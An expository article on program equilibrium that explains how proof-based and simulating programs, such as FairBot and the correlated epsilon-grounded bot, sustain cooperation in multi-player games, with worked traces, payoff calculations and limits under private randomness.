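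Oesterheld wrote in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that none of the existing proof-based programs is enough to prove Tennenholtz's theorem for games with any number of players. In the conversation with Filan, published in February 2026, he said he was "pretty sure" that proof-based programs with shared randomness could reach everything in the folk theorem, probably by borrowing some ideas from simulation, but no paper had proved this at that time.

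### The cost of finding proofs

A program that tries every possible text until it finds a proof takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the designer can choose the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But that proof must fit the details of both programs, so a designer who doesn't know the other program needs a more flexible search. In 2022 they conjectured that two such programs could run on an ordinary computer, and left building them as an open problem.

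A more basic difficulty is that the other program may cooperate without anyone being able to prove it. Cooper and colleagues mention large neural networks, whose output may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about. FairBot defects against such a program even if that program would always have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, since it rewards principals for submitting programs that others can analyse. That only helps if the principals can write such programs for the task.

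### Running the other program

A program can simulate another without understanding its code, so it can run a neural network as easily as a three-line script and respond to what it does. One simple approach is to always copy the action seen in the simulation. This works if the other program doesn't simulate, but two programs that do this will simulate each other forever. The epsilon-grounded bot avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε and otherwise simulating the other program and copying its action.

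A smaller ε lowers a defector's average payoff but makes the simulations longer. In Howard's game, a program that always defects against the epsilon-grounded bot gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of $1 + 2\varepsilon$. This is no more than the 2 from cooperation as long as ε is at most 1/2. Two epsilon-grounded bots simulate each other to an average depth of about 1/ε, which is about a hundred nested runs when ε = 0.01. Filan finds this wasteful compared with a proof, whose length does not depend on ε. Oesterheld replies that a program could first analyse the code and skip most of the runs if it recognises the pattern.

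A shared signal helps simulation more than it helps the other methods. Besides allowing linked outcomes, it lets a program predict the other's actual move, if that move doesn't depend on private numbers. It also lets all the simulations stop together, which matters most with three or more players, because each program has to simulate several others. But to enforce an agreement based on a coin flip, a simulating program also has to look at flips other than the current one, for the same reason that a proof has to cover both sides of the coin.

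### When the principals choose different methods

Two principals who work separately may not choose the same method. Oesterheld's 2022 note examines a prisoner's dilemma without a shared signal, covering the code-comparing program, the epsilon-grounded bot and three programs that use proofs. These three are FairBot, PrudentBot and a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other cooperates". Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit programs that cooperate unconditionally. FairBot and the epsilon-grounded bot cooperate with such programs, although defecting would give them a higher payoff. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

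The code-comparing program does not reach mutual cooperation with any of the other four. Those four all cooperate with one another, and any pair of them is an equilibrium, under conditions on ε and on PrudentBot.

To see why FairBot and the epsilon-grounded bot cooperate, let E be the statement that the epsilon-grounded bot cooperates with FairBot. If E is provable, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the epsilon-grounded bot, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. So □E → E, and by Löb's theorem E is provable. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so the epsilon-grounded bot cooperates too. The program that looks for "if I cooperate, the other cooperates" doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because that statement follows directly from the epsilon-grounded bot's code.

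PrudentBot's original test would reject the epsilon-grounded bot, because that bot cooperates with probability ε even against a program that always defects. Oesterheld changes the test to require defection against that program with probability at least θ. The two bots then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, they cooperate when θ = 0.9. When θ = 0.99, PrudentBot defects, and the epsilon-grounded bot then defects 95% of the time.

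These results ignore limits on proof length, and they concern a game with only one cooperative outcome. With a shared coin, the principals have more to agree on. If one program takes heads to mean that Row defects and the other takes it to mean that Column does, neither follows the other's version of the agreement, however well each can analyse the other. Filan raises a similar worry about simulation, because there are many public sources of random numbers and it isn't obvious which one to use or how to read it.

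### Grounds for choosing

| | Comparing text | Proving | Simulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepts a reworded program** | No | Yes, if it finds a proof | Yes |
| **Works with opaque programs** | Only with identical copies | Rarely | Yes |
| **Running cost** | Reading the texts once | Exponential in proof length if the search is exhaustive | About 1/ε nested runs for two epsilon-grounded bots |
| **Three or more players** | Yes | No general theorem as of February 2026 | Yes, with a shared signal |

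If the principals can agree on a file beforehand, comparing text takes the least computation and is the easiest method to verify. It even works for neural networks, since checking that two files are identical doesn't require understanding them. If the principals write their programs independently, they need one of the other methods. Proof suits short programs written to be analysed, particularly in two-player games. Simulation suits programs that can be run but not analysed, and it is the only one of these more robust methods that has a general folk theorem for more than two players.

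A designer can also combine methods. Filan suggests a program that first checks whether the other program's text is identical to its own, and starts a simulation only if it isn't. Two copies of this program cooperate at once. If their texts differ by a stray space, they still cooperate, but the simulation takes some extra computing time.

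## Writing programs that simulate one another from a shared random sequence

It is easy to write a program that simulates one opponent, but harder to write one that simulates two, because each simulation may start two more. Cooper and colleagues use the shared random sequence to make all the simulations stop at the same point. Their program extends the epsilon-grounded bot, which Oesterheld designed for two-player games.

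### The epsilon-grounded bot

The epsilon-grounded bot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two of these bots meet, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last. The chance of at least $k$ nested simulations is $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. With ε = 0.1, they run 50 or more nested simulations in about 0.5% of plays. The innermost program cooperates without simulating its opponent, the program that called it copies this, and so on up to the real program, so both players always cooperate.

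Oesterheld compares the bot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The bot's innermost simulation corresponds to the first round and each level above it to a later round, but only the last round is actually played.

The same construction works for any repeated-game strategy that responds only to the opponent's last action. The program makes the strategy's opening move instead of cooperating, and follows the strategy's response rule instead of copying. It then has the same weaknesses as the strategy. Against a player who always defects, tit for tat does worse than its opponent only in the first round. In Howard's game, the bot likewise averages 1 − ε against a program that always defects, slightly less than the 1 it would get by defecting too.

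Defecting only some of the time does not pay either. If a program defects with probability $d$, the bot defects with probability $(1-\varepsilon)d$. A player in Howard's game gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 when the other player defects, so the deviating player averages

$$2 + d - 2(1-\varepsilon)d = 2 - (1-2\varepsilon)d,$$

which is never more than 2 if ε is at most 1/2.

However, responding to a single action severely restricts the bot. Filan gives two well-known strategies that it cannot use. Win-stay, lose-switch repeats its own last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so it depends on both players' last actions. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent first defects and then defects forever, so it depends on the whole history. A program would have to run more than one simulation to follow either strategy.

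### Two simulations at every level

With three players, the obvious extension is to cooperate with probability ε and otherwise run both of the other programs. Let $x$ be the probability that such a program ever halts. It halts immediately with probability ε. Otherwise both of its simulations have to halt, which has probability $x^2$ if they use independent random numbers. So

$$x = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)x^2.$$

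This equation has two solutions, $x = 1$ and $x = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. When ε is below 1/2, the second is smaller and is the halting probability. For ε = 0.1 it equals 1/9, so a program runs forever with probability 8/9.

Cooper and colleagues show that the smaller solution is the right one by following the probability that the simulations go at most $t$ levels deep. For ε = 0.1, this probability is 0.1 for $t = 0$, then 0.109, 0.1107 and 0.1110 for the next three values of $t$. It keeps rising towards 1/9 but never exceeds it, because putting any probability up to 1/9 into the right-hand side of the equation gives another probability up to 1/9.

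Each program starts 1.8 simulations on average, so the average number of simulations grows from 1.8 at the first level to 3.24 at the second and about 357 at the tenth. Raising ε to 1/2 makes the program halt with probability 1, but the average total number of simulations is still infinite, and the program ignores its opponents half the time. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs of this type can fail to halt whenever each starts more than one simulation on average. The result also applies to two-player games in which each program simulates both its opponent and itself.

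### Finding out who defected first

A program can avoid this growth by choosing one of the other players at random and simulating only that player. This is enough in some games. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff and each defector instead adds 2 to their own. Every program cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise simulates another player chosen at random and copies its action.

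Suppose player 1 deviates by defecting with probability $q$. Let $p$ be the probability that player 2 then defects, which is the same for player 3. Each of them simulates player 1 with probability $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ and the other with the same probability, so

$$p = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}(q + p), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,q.$$

Player 1 gains $q$ from defecting and loses $2p$ from the others' response. Defecting is not profitable if ε is at most 1/3. The players can also simulate one another in a circle, with 1 simulating 2, 2 simulating 3, and 3 simulating 1. They don't need to know who defected first, because defecting in response punishes everyone.

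Cooper and colleagues then construct a game in which it does matter who defected first. Players 2 and 3 each cooperate or defect. Player 1 cooperates, punishes player 2 or punishes player 3. Each player's payoff is the sum of what the three actions contribute:

| Action | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 2 cooperates** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Player 2 defects** | 0 | 8 | 0 |
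| **Player 3 cooperates** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Player 3 defects** | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player 1 punishes player 2** | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| **Player 1 punishes player 3** | 0 | 3 | −3 |

If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If player 2 alone defects, she gets 11. Player 3 defecting too lowers her payoff by 3, and player 1 punishing her lowers it by another 3. Both responses together leave her with 5, less than the 6 she gets when everyone cooperates. Either one alone leaves her with 8, so both are needed to deter her.

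Now suppose player 2 always defects, player 1's program simulates player 2 or player 3 with equal probability, and ε is negligible. Player 3's program simulates player 2 and defects in response. Player 1's program therefore finds a defection whichever player it simulates. If it punishes the player it simulated, it punishes player 2 half the time and player 3 the other half. The transfers cancel out on average, so player 2 gets 8, more than if she had cooperated.

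Player 1's program can't deter both other players by simulating one of them more often. To deter player 2, the probability of simulating her has to exceed the probability of simulating player 3 by at least 2/3, and deterring player 3 requires the opposite. Cooper and colleagues also rule out always punishing the same player and always punishing the player that the program did not simulate. To punish the right player, the program has to look at both players and at the order in which they defected.

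### The correlated bot

Cooper and colleagues call their solution the correlated epsilon-grounded bot. It reads from the shared sequence how many earlier rounds to simulate, and then runs every program in each of those rounds:

```
T = position of the first shared number below ε, counting from 0
for each round t from 1 to T
    for each player j, including me
        run j's program on the shared sequence
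            with its first T + 1 − t numbers removed
        record its action, or a blank if it used private numbers
apply my policy to the record, and play the action it gives
```

The first line sets the program's time step, $T$. If the first shared number is below ε, then $T = 0$ and the program skips the simulations. The time step is $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Programs that use the same ε have the same time step because they read it from the same sequence.

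The loops build up a history one round at a time. For round 1, the program removes the first $T$ numbers, so the sequence begins with the number below ε. Every program it runs on this shortened sequence has time step 0 and acts without running any simulations. For round 2, it removes one number fewer, so the simulated programs have time step 1 and use round 1 as their history. This continues until round $T$, when it removes only one number.

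The last line applies the player's policy, a rule that turns a history into an action. The policy can depend on every player's action in every simulated round, including its own player's, so it can be grim trigger, win-stay lose-switch or any other computable strategy for the repeated game. The program also gives the policy the first number of the shared sequence and one private number, in case it needs to randomise.

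Cooper and colleagues compare their correlated bot with DiGiovanni and Clifton's 2023 design, which also makes simulations stop together. In the 2023 design, a shared random device detects how deeply nested each program is and gives the same answer to all programs at the same depth. Those programs can also read one another's probabilities directly, so they need to simulate each opponent only once. The correlated bot observes only individual actions, but it can observe them over many rounds.

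### A trace with three players

In the game where player 1 has to punish the right player, if ε = 0.2 and the shared sequence begins 0.63, 0.41, 0.88, 0.07, then $T = 3$, because the first number below 0.2 is at position 3, counting from 0. Player 1's policy is to cooperate until player 2 or 3 defects, and then to punish whoever defected first. The policy of players 2 and 3 is to cooperate until one of them defects, and then to defect.

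If all three submit the correlated bot with these policies, every program in round 1 has an empty history and cooperates. In rounds 2 and 3 the programs find only cooperation in the record, so they cooperate again, and they do the same in the real play. If player 2 instead submits a program that always defects, the actions are:

| Round | Shared sequence | Time step | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
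|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.07, … | 0 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| **2** | 0.88, 0.07, … | 1 | Punishes player 2 | Defects | Defects |
| **3** | 0.41, 0.88, 0.07, … | 2 | Punishes player 2 | Defects | Defects |
| **Real play** | 0.63, 0.41, 0.88, 0.07, … | 3 | Punishes player 2 | Defects | Defects |

Players 2 and 3 both defect from round 2 onwards. But the record also contains round 1, in which player 2 defected and player 3 did not, so player 1's program correctly punishes player 2. Player 2 gets 5 in the real play.

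She does better when the first shared number is below ε, because the other programs then have no history and cooperate. She gets 11 in those plays and 5 in all others, an average of $5 + 6\varepsilon$. With ε = 0.2, this is 6.2, slightly more than the 6 she would get by cooperating. The value 0.2 keeps the trace short, but ε has to be at most 1/6 to deter a program that always defects. With ε = 0.1, she would average 5.6.

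A policy can also use the shared numbers as a coin. In the two-player game with payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, the players could agree that Row alone defects on heads and Column alone on tails. The policy should not simply call it heads when the sequence begins with a number below 1/2. At time step 0 the first number is always below ε, so round 1 would always come out heads. The policy can correct for this by rescaling the first number $r$:

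$$q = \frac{r}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ if } r < \varepsilon, \qquad q = \frac{r-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Now $q$ is uniform between 0 and 1 at every time step. For the sequence in the trace, it is 0.35 in round 1, 0.85 in round 2, about 0.26 in round 3 and about 0.54 in the real play. Row alone should therefore defect in rounds 1 and 3, and Column alone in round 2 and the real play. Each program can calculate these values from its own copy of the sequence and compare them with the recorded actions to detect an opponent that follows the agreement only when the coin is favourable. Cooper and colleagues note that policies of this kind would work, although their proof uses a fixed list of outcomes, one for each round.

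### Counting the simulations

The correlated bot repeats a great deal of work. A program with time step 1 in a three-player game runs three simulations. A program with time step 2 starts six simulations itself, and three of these have time step 1 and run three more each, which makes 15. In the trace, each real program has time step 3. It starts nine simulations, three of which run 15 more each and three of which run three more each:

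$$9 + 3 \cdot 15 + 3 \cdot 3 = 63 = 4^3 - 1.$$

With $n$ players and time step $T$, the total is $(n+1)^T - 1$. The total grows so fast that its average over all plays can be infinite, even though every play ends with probability 1. In three-player games where all programs use the same ε, the average is infinite if ε is 3/4 or less. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that it is infinite if at least two players use an ε below 1/2.

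But most of the 63 simulations repeat earlier ones. They involve only three programs and three shortened sequences, which begin with 0.41, 0.88 and 0.07. If the program stores each result and reuses it, a technique called memoization, it needs only 9 simulations. It can start with round 1, in which no program simulates another, and use the stored results in every later round.

With stored results, a program needs at most $nT$ simulations in a game with $n$ players at time step $T$. At time step 10, a program in a three-player game would run 30 simulations with stored results and 1,048,575 without them. At ε = 0.2, the time step is 10 or more in about 11% of plays. The average time step is $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, so with three players and stored results, the average number of simulations is 12 for ε = 0.2 and 297 for ε = 0.01.

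The policies also take time to process the history. Cooper and colleagues prove that with memoization the average running time is finite. If each policy's running time is at most polynomial in the length of the history, the average running time is at most polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the smallest value that any player uses.

### Different values of epsilon and different sequences

Principals who write their programs separately may choose different values of ε. Cooper and colleagues prove that correlated bots still halt with probability 1, whatever positive values they use. In the proof, the stopping point is the first number in the sequence below the smallest ε. No program reads past this number, and a program that reaches it doesn't simulate anyone. Every simulation removes at least one number from the front of the sequence, so the stopping point gets closer with each level of simulation.

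Although the programs halt, they may simulate different histories. Suppose player 1's program uses ε = 0.1 and the other two use 0.2, and the sequence begins 0.63, 0.41, 0.15, 0.88, 0.07. Player 1's program reads up to 0.07 and simulates four rounds. The other two stop at 0.15 and simulate only two, which are rounds 3 and 4 of player 1's simulation. If player 3's program defected in round 1, player 1's program punishes player 3 in rounds 3 and 4, but the other programs have no record of that defection. A policy that punishes every unexplained departure from the agreement would then punish player 1.

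Oesterheld tells Filan that the match with a repeated game depends on every program using the same ε and the same source of random numbers. He says that slightly different values of ε make the programs' behaviour harder to analyse but don't stop them working altogether.

Programs that use different sequences have a more serious problem. Oesterheld first answered that they would halt where both sequences gave the signal to stop, but later corrected this in a note on the transcript. Each program passes its own sequence to all its simulations, so the simulations stop as usual and show a consistent history. But the other real programs use different sequences and simulate different histories, so all the programs' real actions are independent, as they would be without a shared sequence.

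### Simulating a different kind of program

One player may also submit a program that is not a correlated bot. A program that ignores its opponents causes no difficulty, since it halts without simulating anyone. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs still halt with probability 1 if the unusual program meets these conditions:

- It does not directly simulate itself against the other submitted programs.
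- When it simulates the others, it passes on the shared sequence with at most some fixed number of entries removed from the front. It may also pass on the whole sequence.
- It starts only finitely many simulations, and it halts if they all do.
- It does not pass on exceptional sequences that would never occur by chance. A sequence that repeats 0.5 forever, for example, never falls below a small ε, so a bot that received it would search forever.

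A program that runs player 1's program and copies its action meets these conditions. Two copies of this program would simulate each other forever, but a single copy playing with correlated bots halts. The copy passes on the sequence unchanged, while the bots shorten it every time they simulate the copy. Eventually the sequence begins with a number below ε, and player 1's bot acts without simulating anyone.

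If the copying program removes one number before it runs player 1's program, it still halts but may take longer. When the sequence begins with a number below ε, the copying program discards that number and the simulations continue. They are certain to end only when two consecutive numbers are below ε. For ε = 0.2, it takes 30 numbers on average to get two in a row below ε, compared with 5 to get one.

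Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined if the programs don't halt. They consider only programs that halt against the others when checking whether a player could gain by deviating. They also assume that a program can instantly compare a random number with ε. Otherwise the comparison could take arbitrarily long, because any number of the leading digits might match.

### Why a simulated program cannot tell that it is simulated

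A program that could detect simulation would cooperate when simulated and defect in the real play. The correlated bot prevents this by giving a simulated program the same kind of input as a real one. Both receive the code of the other programs and an endless sequence of independent random numbers. Removing the first few numbers from this sequence leaves another of the same kind.

In the trace, the programs in round 3 receive a sequence that begins 0.41, 0.88, 0.07. The real sequence in another play could be the same. A program that doesn't use private numbers is deterministic, so with the same input it must take the same action in both cases. It can work out that its time step is 2, but it can't determine whether its action will count or whether another program is simulating it from time step 3 or later.

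Of all plays whose real time step is at least 2, a fraction ε have a real time step of exactly 2. With ε = 0.2, a program at time step 2 is therefore in the real play with probability 1/5 and in a simulated round with probability 4/5. The same holds at every other time step. The situation is similar to a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, where players know how many rounds they have played but not whether the current one is the last.

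This depends on the programs having no other information. On an ordinary computer, a program might learn that another program had started it by checking a clock or the list of active calls. Whoever runs the programs would have to hide such information or make it the same in simulated and real runs.

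## What programs can achieve with private randomness only

The correlated bot relies on a random sequence that every program receives. Without a shared sequence, a program can run the same steps on its private one. Cooper and colleagues call the result the uncorrelated epsilon-grounded bot. These bots can uphold fewer agreements than correlated bots, and no method of simulating one another closes the gap completely.

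### Every program simulates its own history

The uncorrelated bot reads its time step from its own numbers. It has no copy of the other players' numbers, so it passes its own sequence, shortened as before, to every program it simulates. Cooper and colleagues prove essentially the same halting and running-time results for this bot as for correlated bots.

Suppose ε = 0.2, player 1's sequence begins 0.63, 0.41, 0.88, 0.07 and player 2's begins 0.35, 0.12. Player 1's program simulates three rounds and player 2's simulates one, and the two histories are independent. Each program's action has the same probabilities as it would with a shared sequence, but the two actions are not correlated.

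Oesterheld explains to Filan why this weakens punishments. Suppose two players want to deter a third, Alice, from defecting. The first player's program simulates a history in which Alice defects and both of the others punish her, so it punishes her in the real game. But the second player's program simulates a different history, in which everyone cooperates, so it cooperates. Neither program simulated the real outcome. Alice's real action may not match either history, because her program reads random numbers that nobody else has.

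### Three pirates and their lawyers

Cooper and colleagues use a game to show what programs lose when they have only private randomness. In the game, three pirates have plundered 30 gold pieces, and each can cooperate, defect by running off with more than a fair share, or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split.

| What the pirates do | What they get |
|---|---|
| **All cooperate** | 10 each |
| **One hires a lawyer, the others cooperate** | 9 for the pirate with the lawyer, 10 for the others |
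| **Two or three hire lawyers** | 9 each, whatever any third pirate does |
| **At least one defects, at most one hires a lawyer** | 14 for each of the first two defectors in numerical order, 0 for everyone else |

The pirates would like to cooperate and get 10 each, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector. Pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting unless both others hire lawyers, in which case she gets 9. The same is true of pirate 2, since at most one other defector comes before him in the order. But pirates 1 and 2 can leave pirate 3 with nothing by both defecting.

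Correlated bots can reach any strictly individually rational payoffs that are feasible with correlation, including 10 each. They cooperate as long as the record contains only cooperation, and otherwise hire a lawyer. A pirate who always defects gets 14 if the first shared number is below ε, because the other programs then have no history, and 9 otherwise. The pirate's average payoff is $9 + 5\varepsilon$, which is at most 10 if ε is at most 1/5. Cooper and colleagues prove that the same bound deters every other deviation.

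Now suppose the pirates submit uncorrelated bots that always cooperate with one another. Pirate 1 can replace hers with this program:

```
find the first of my numbers below ε
if the number after it is below 3/4
    then defect
    else cooperate
```

When a bot simulates pirate 1's program, it removes numbers from the front of its sequence, but never the first number below ε or anything after it. The number that decides whether pirate 1 defects is therefore the same in every simulated round. Pirate 2's program finds either that she defects in every round or that she never does, and it finds defection with probability 3/4. Pirate 3's program also finds defection with probability 3/4, but from different numbers, and pirate 1's real program uses different numbers again. So whether she defects, whether pirate 2's program detects it and whether pirate 3's program detects it are all independent.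 (The detection probabilities are in fact slightly below 3/4, because a program sometimes has no history, but this only helps her.)

If the other programs respond to a defection by hiring a lawyer, both do so in 9/16 of plays, and pirate 1 gets 9. In the other 7/16 she gets 14 if she defects and 10 if she cooperates, which averages 13. If she defects with probability $q$ instead of 3/4, her payoff is

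$$9q^2 + (1-q^2)(10+4q) = 10 + 4q - q^2 - 4q^3,$$

which equals 10.75 at $q = 3/4$.

If the other programs respond by defecting, she gets 14 whenever she defects, and 10 whenever all three programs happen to cooperate. Her payoff is

$$14q + 10(1-q)^3,$$

which equals 10 21/32, or about 10.66, at $q = 3/4$. A mixture of the two responses is no better, because one pirate's lawyer is useless if the other punisher defects. So pirate 1 gains whatever the others do, and uncorrelated bots that always cooperate are not an equilibrium.

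The deviation works only for probabilities between about 0.69 and 0.88. At lower probabilities, the threat of defection deters her, because she usually cooperates and then gets nothing if either of the others defects. At higher probabilities, both of the other programs usually detect her, so the threat of lawyers deters her.

This deviation would fail with a shared sequence, because all three programs would read the same number after the stopping point. The other two would then both hire lawyers in exactly the plays where she defects, except when they have no history.

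### The agreements that uncorrelated bots can uphold

Pirate 1's method works against uncorrelated bots in any game. A player can use the number after the stopping point to deviate with any probability $q$. Each other program then detects the deviation with probability at most $q$, independently of the others and of the real action. Cooper and colleagues use this to derive a condition that every equilibrium of uncorrelated bots must meet.

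Let $s_i$ be the strategy that player *i* follows under the agreement, and $v_i$ the resulting payoff. Before anyone deviates, each other player *j* chooses a punishment plan $S_j$, which gives a response to every action that player *i* might deviate to. The deviating player then chooses the probability $q$ and a strategy $d$ to play instead of $s_i$. Write $S_j(d)$ for player *j*'s average response when the deviating action comes from $d$. The payoffs have to be feasible without correlation, and for every player *i*,

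$$v_i \;\ge\; \min_{S}\; \max_{q,\,d}\; u_i\Big((1-q)s_i + q\,d,\;\; \big((1-q)s_j + q\,S_j(d)\big)_{j \ne i}\Big).$$

In words, the other players must have a punishment plan that makes every deviation unprofitable, even though each of them independently carries it out with only probability $q$. The plan can depend on the deviating action but not on $q$.

This condition is also almost sufficient. Cooper and colleagues prove that uncorrelated bots can reach the payoffs if every deviation lowers the player's payoff by at least $\lambda q$, for some fixed $\lambda > 0$. (The printed proposition has this term with the opposite sign, but the proof uses the condition as given here.) The bots replace each random strategy with a fixed sequence of actions, one per time step, with the right frequencies. If a player's program departs from the sequence in some round, the departure is visible in the history.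 As ε shrinks, the probability of detecting a deviation approaches the probability of the deviation itself.

When $q$ is very small, a designer can check the condition with a simple sum, because two rare events almost never happen together. The designer takes what the deviating player gains if nobody responds and adds the effect of each other player's response on its own. If the total is positive whatever the responses, the bots can't uphold the agreement. The pirates pass this test because pirate 1 gains four gold pieces by defecting but loses ten if a single other pirate defects. However, she can profit by deviating most of the time, so checking only small deviations isn't enough.

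### Mixed agreements in two-player games

Even with two players, uncorrelated bots can uphold agreements that the original epsilon-grounded bot can't. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a trust game. Player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2. If player 1 sends them, they double to 6 dollars, and player 2 keeps either 4 dollars (greedy) or 2 dollars (charitable) and returns the rest.

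| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is charitable |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |

Suppose the players want player 1 to send every time and player 2 to be greedy about half the time, which gives each of them about 3. Player 2's policy is to be charitable in odd rounds and greedy in even ones. Player 1's policy is to send unless the last simulated round was odd and player 2 was greedy in it, in which case player 1 keeps the money.

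With ε = 0.1, player 2's real program is in an odd round in about 53% of plays, so player 1 averages about 3.05 and player 2 about 2.95. If player 2 submits a program that is always greedy, player 1's program keeps the money in about 47% of plays, and player 2's average falls to about 2.11.

The original bot responds only to the other player's last action and has no access to the round number, so it would have to treat greed that the agreement allows the same way as greed that breaks it. It therefore can't uphold any agreement in which player 1 always sends and player 2 randomises.

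### Payoffs that add up separately

In the pirates game, a single lawyer is worthless to the punishers, which is why detecting pirate 1 separately is so damaging. This problem disappears if payoffs are additively separable. The averages then depend only on how often each player takes each action, and those frequencies are the same with private sequences as with a shared one. Cooper and colleagues conclude that in such games, uncorrelated bots can reach any payoffs that are feasible without correlation and strictly individually rational.

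The three-player game in which player 1 has to punish whoever defected first is of this type, and the policies from the earlier trace still work. If player 2 defects with probability $q$, she gains $5q$. Player 1's program and player 3's program each detect this with probability at least $q(1-\varepsilon)$, and each response costs her 3. Her net gain is at most

$$5q - 6q(1-\varepsilon) = (6\varepsilon - 1)q,$$

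which is negative if ε is below 1/6.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and player 2 always defects. With private sequences, both other players punish her in 81% of plays, and she gets 5. Only one punishes her in 18% of plays, and she gets 8. Neither punishes her in the remaining 1%, and she gets 11. Her average payoff is 5.6, the same as with a shared sequence.

In a single play, however, the punishment may now be incomplete or seem unprovoked. If player 2 defects only some of the time, player 1's program may punish her in a play where she cooperates. This doesn't affect the equilibrium, because the theorem concerns averages.

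### Sampling the other program more than once

The uncorrelated bot is only one way to write a simulating program. To study the alternatives, Cooper and colleagues define a program as simulationist if it uses the other players' programs only by running them. It may choose the random numbers for these runs and the programs that the simulated program receives as opponents. Each of these opponents must be either a submitted program or itself simulationist.

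Without the last condition, a program could get around the ban on comparing text by simulating player 2's program against an opponent that cooperates only with one exact text. If player 2's program copies its opponent's action, its own action would then reveal whether it has that text.

In a second trust game, other simulationist programs can do better than uncorrelated bots. Player 1 again either keeps 3 dollars or sends them to player 2, which doubles them. This time player 2 either keeps all 6 dollars (greedy) or returns 4 (fair).

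| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

Uncorrelated bots can't uphold the outcome in which player 1 sends and player 2 is fair. If player 2 is greedy with a small probability $q$, he gains 4 in those plays, while player 1's program keeps the money with probability at most $q$, which costs him 2. His payoff is at least

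$$(1-q)(2+4q) = 2 + 2q - 4q^2.$$

At $q = 1/4$ this is 2.25, more than the 2 he gets by always being fair.

But suppose player 2 submits a program that is simply fair, without simulating anyone. Player 1's program splits its random sequence into the odd-numbered and the even-numbered entries, runs player 2's program once on each, and sends the money only if both runs are fair. If player 2 switches to a program that is greedy with probability $q$, both runs are fair with probability $(1-q)^2$, so he gets

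$$(1-q)^2(2+4q) = 2 - 6q^2 + 4q^3,$$

which is less than 2 for every $q$ above 0. Player 1 has no reason to deviate either, since sending to a fair player is worth 4 and keeping is worth 3. The two programs are therefore an equilibrium.

Sampling twice works because it makes small amounts of greed twice as likely to have consequences. Player 1's program could take many more samples, and Oesterheld mentions 10,000 to Filan. But it can sample repeatedly only because player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone. If each program ran two independent simulations of the other, the simulations could multiply forever, as they do for the simple three-player bots.

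Cooper and colleagues sketch a more general program that samples each player several times, but only from time steps earlier than its own, so that it still halts. It also checks whether an unexpected action was a justified punishment of another player. They conjecture which equilibria such programs can reach but don't prove the conjecture.

### Why late deviations escape notice

More samples don't solve the pirates' problem. Cooper and colleagues prove a limit on all simulationist programs with private randomness, provided the programs still halt when one player submits a different program that halts on all the same inputs. This condition excludes programs that punish a deviation by running forever.

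The proof assigns a time step to every program, including those not designed to have one. A program's time step is the greatest depth of nested simulations that it starts when it runs on its random sequence. A program that simulates no other program has time step 0, one that simulates only such programs has time step 1, and so on. Each real program has its own private sequence, so the players' time steps are independent.

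Player *i* can now deviate as follows:

1. The new program runs player *i*'s old program and measures its time step.
2. If the time step is below some threshold $t_0$, the new program gives the same action as the old one.
3. If the time step is $t_0$ or more, it plays something else.

Another player's program at time step $t_0$ or lower simulates player *i* only at time steps below $t_0$, where the new program acts exactly like the old one. It can't compare the two programs' texts, so it must also act as before. Only a program at time step $t_0 + 1$ or higher can detect the deviation. In an equilibrium, no such deviation is profitable for any threshold $t_0$.

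For the pirates, this means that no simulationist programs can make all three always cooperate in equilibrium. Let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the time steps of pirates 1 and 2, and let $t_0$ be the highest threshold that $T_1$ reaches with probability at least 3/4.

1. Suppose pirate 1 defects whenever $T_1 \ge t_0$. Punishing her by defecting doesn't deter her, since she gets 14 in at least 3/4 of plays, an average of at least 10.5. The others must therefore use lawyers.
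2. Let $p$ be the probability that she defects and $r$ the probability that pirate 2's program detects it. Even if pirate 3's program always hires a lawyer in response, her net gain is $4p(1-r) - r$. To make this zero or less, $r$ has to be at least $4p/(4p+1)$, which is at least 3/4 because $p$ is.
3. Pirate 2's program can detect the deviation only if $T_2 \ge t_0 + 1$, so this must have probability at least 3/4.
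4. Now suppose pirate 2 defects whenever $T_2 \ge t_0 + 1$. By the same reasoning, pirate 1's program must detect this with probability at least 3/4, which requires $T_1 \ge t_0 + 2$ with probability at least 3/4.
5. But $t_0$ was the highest threshold that $T_1$ reaches with that probability, which is a contradiction.

Each of the two pirates has to look further back than the other, and they can't both do so often enough. A shared sequence avoids this problem because correlated bots with the same ε always have the same time step and detect a deviation together.

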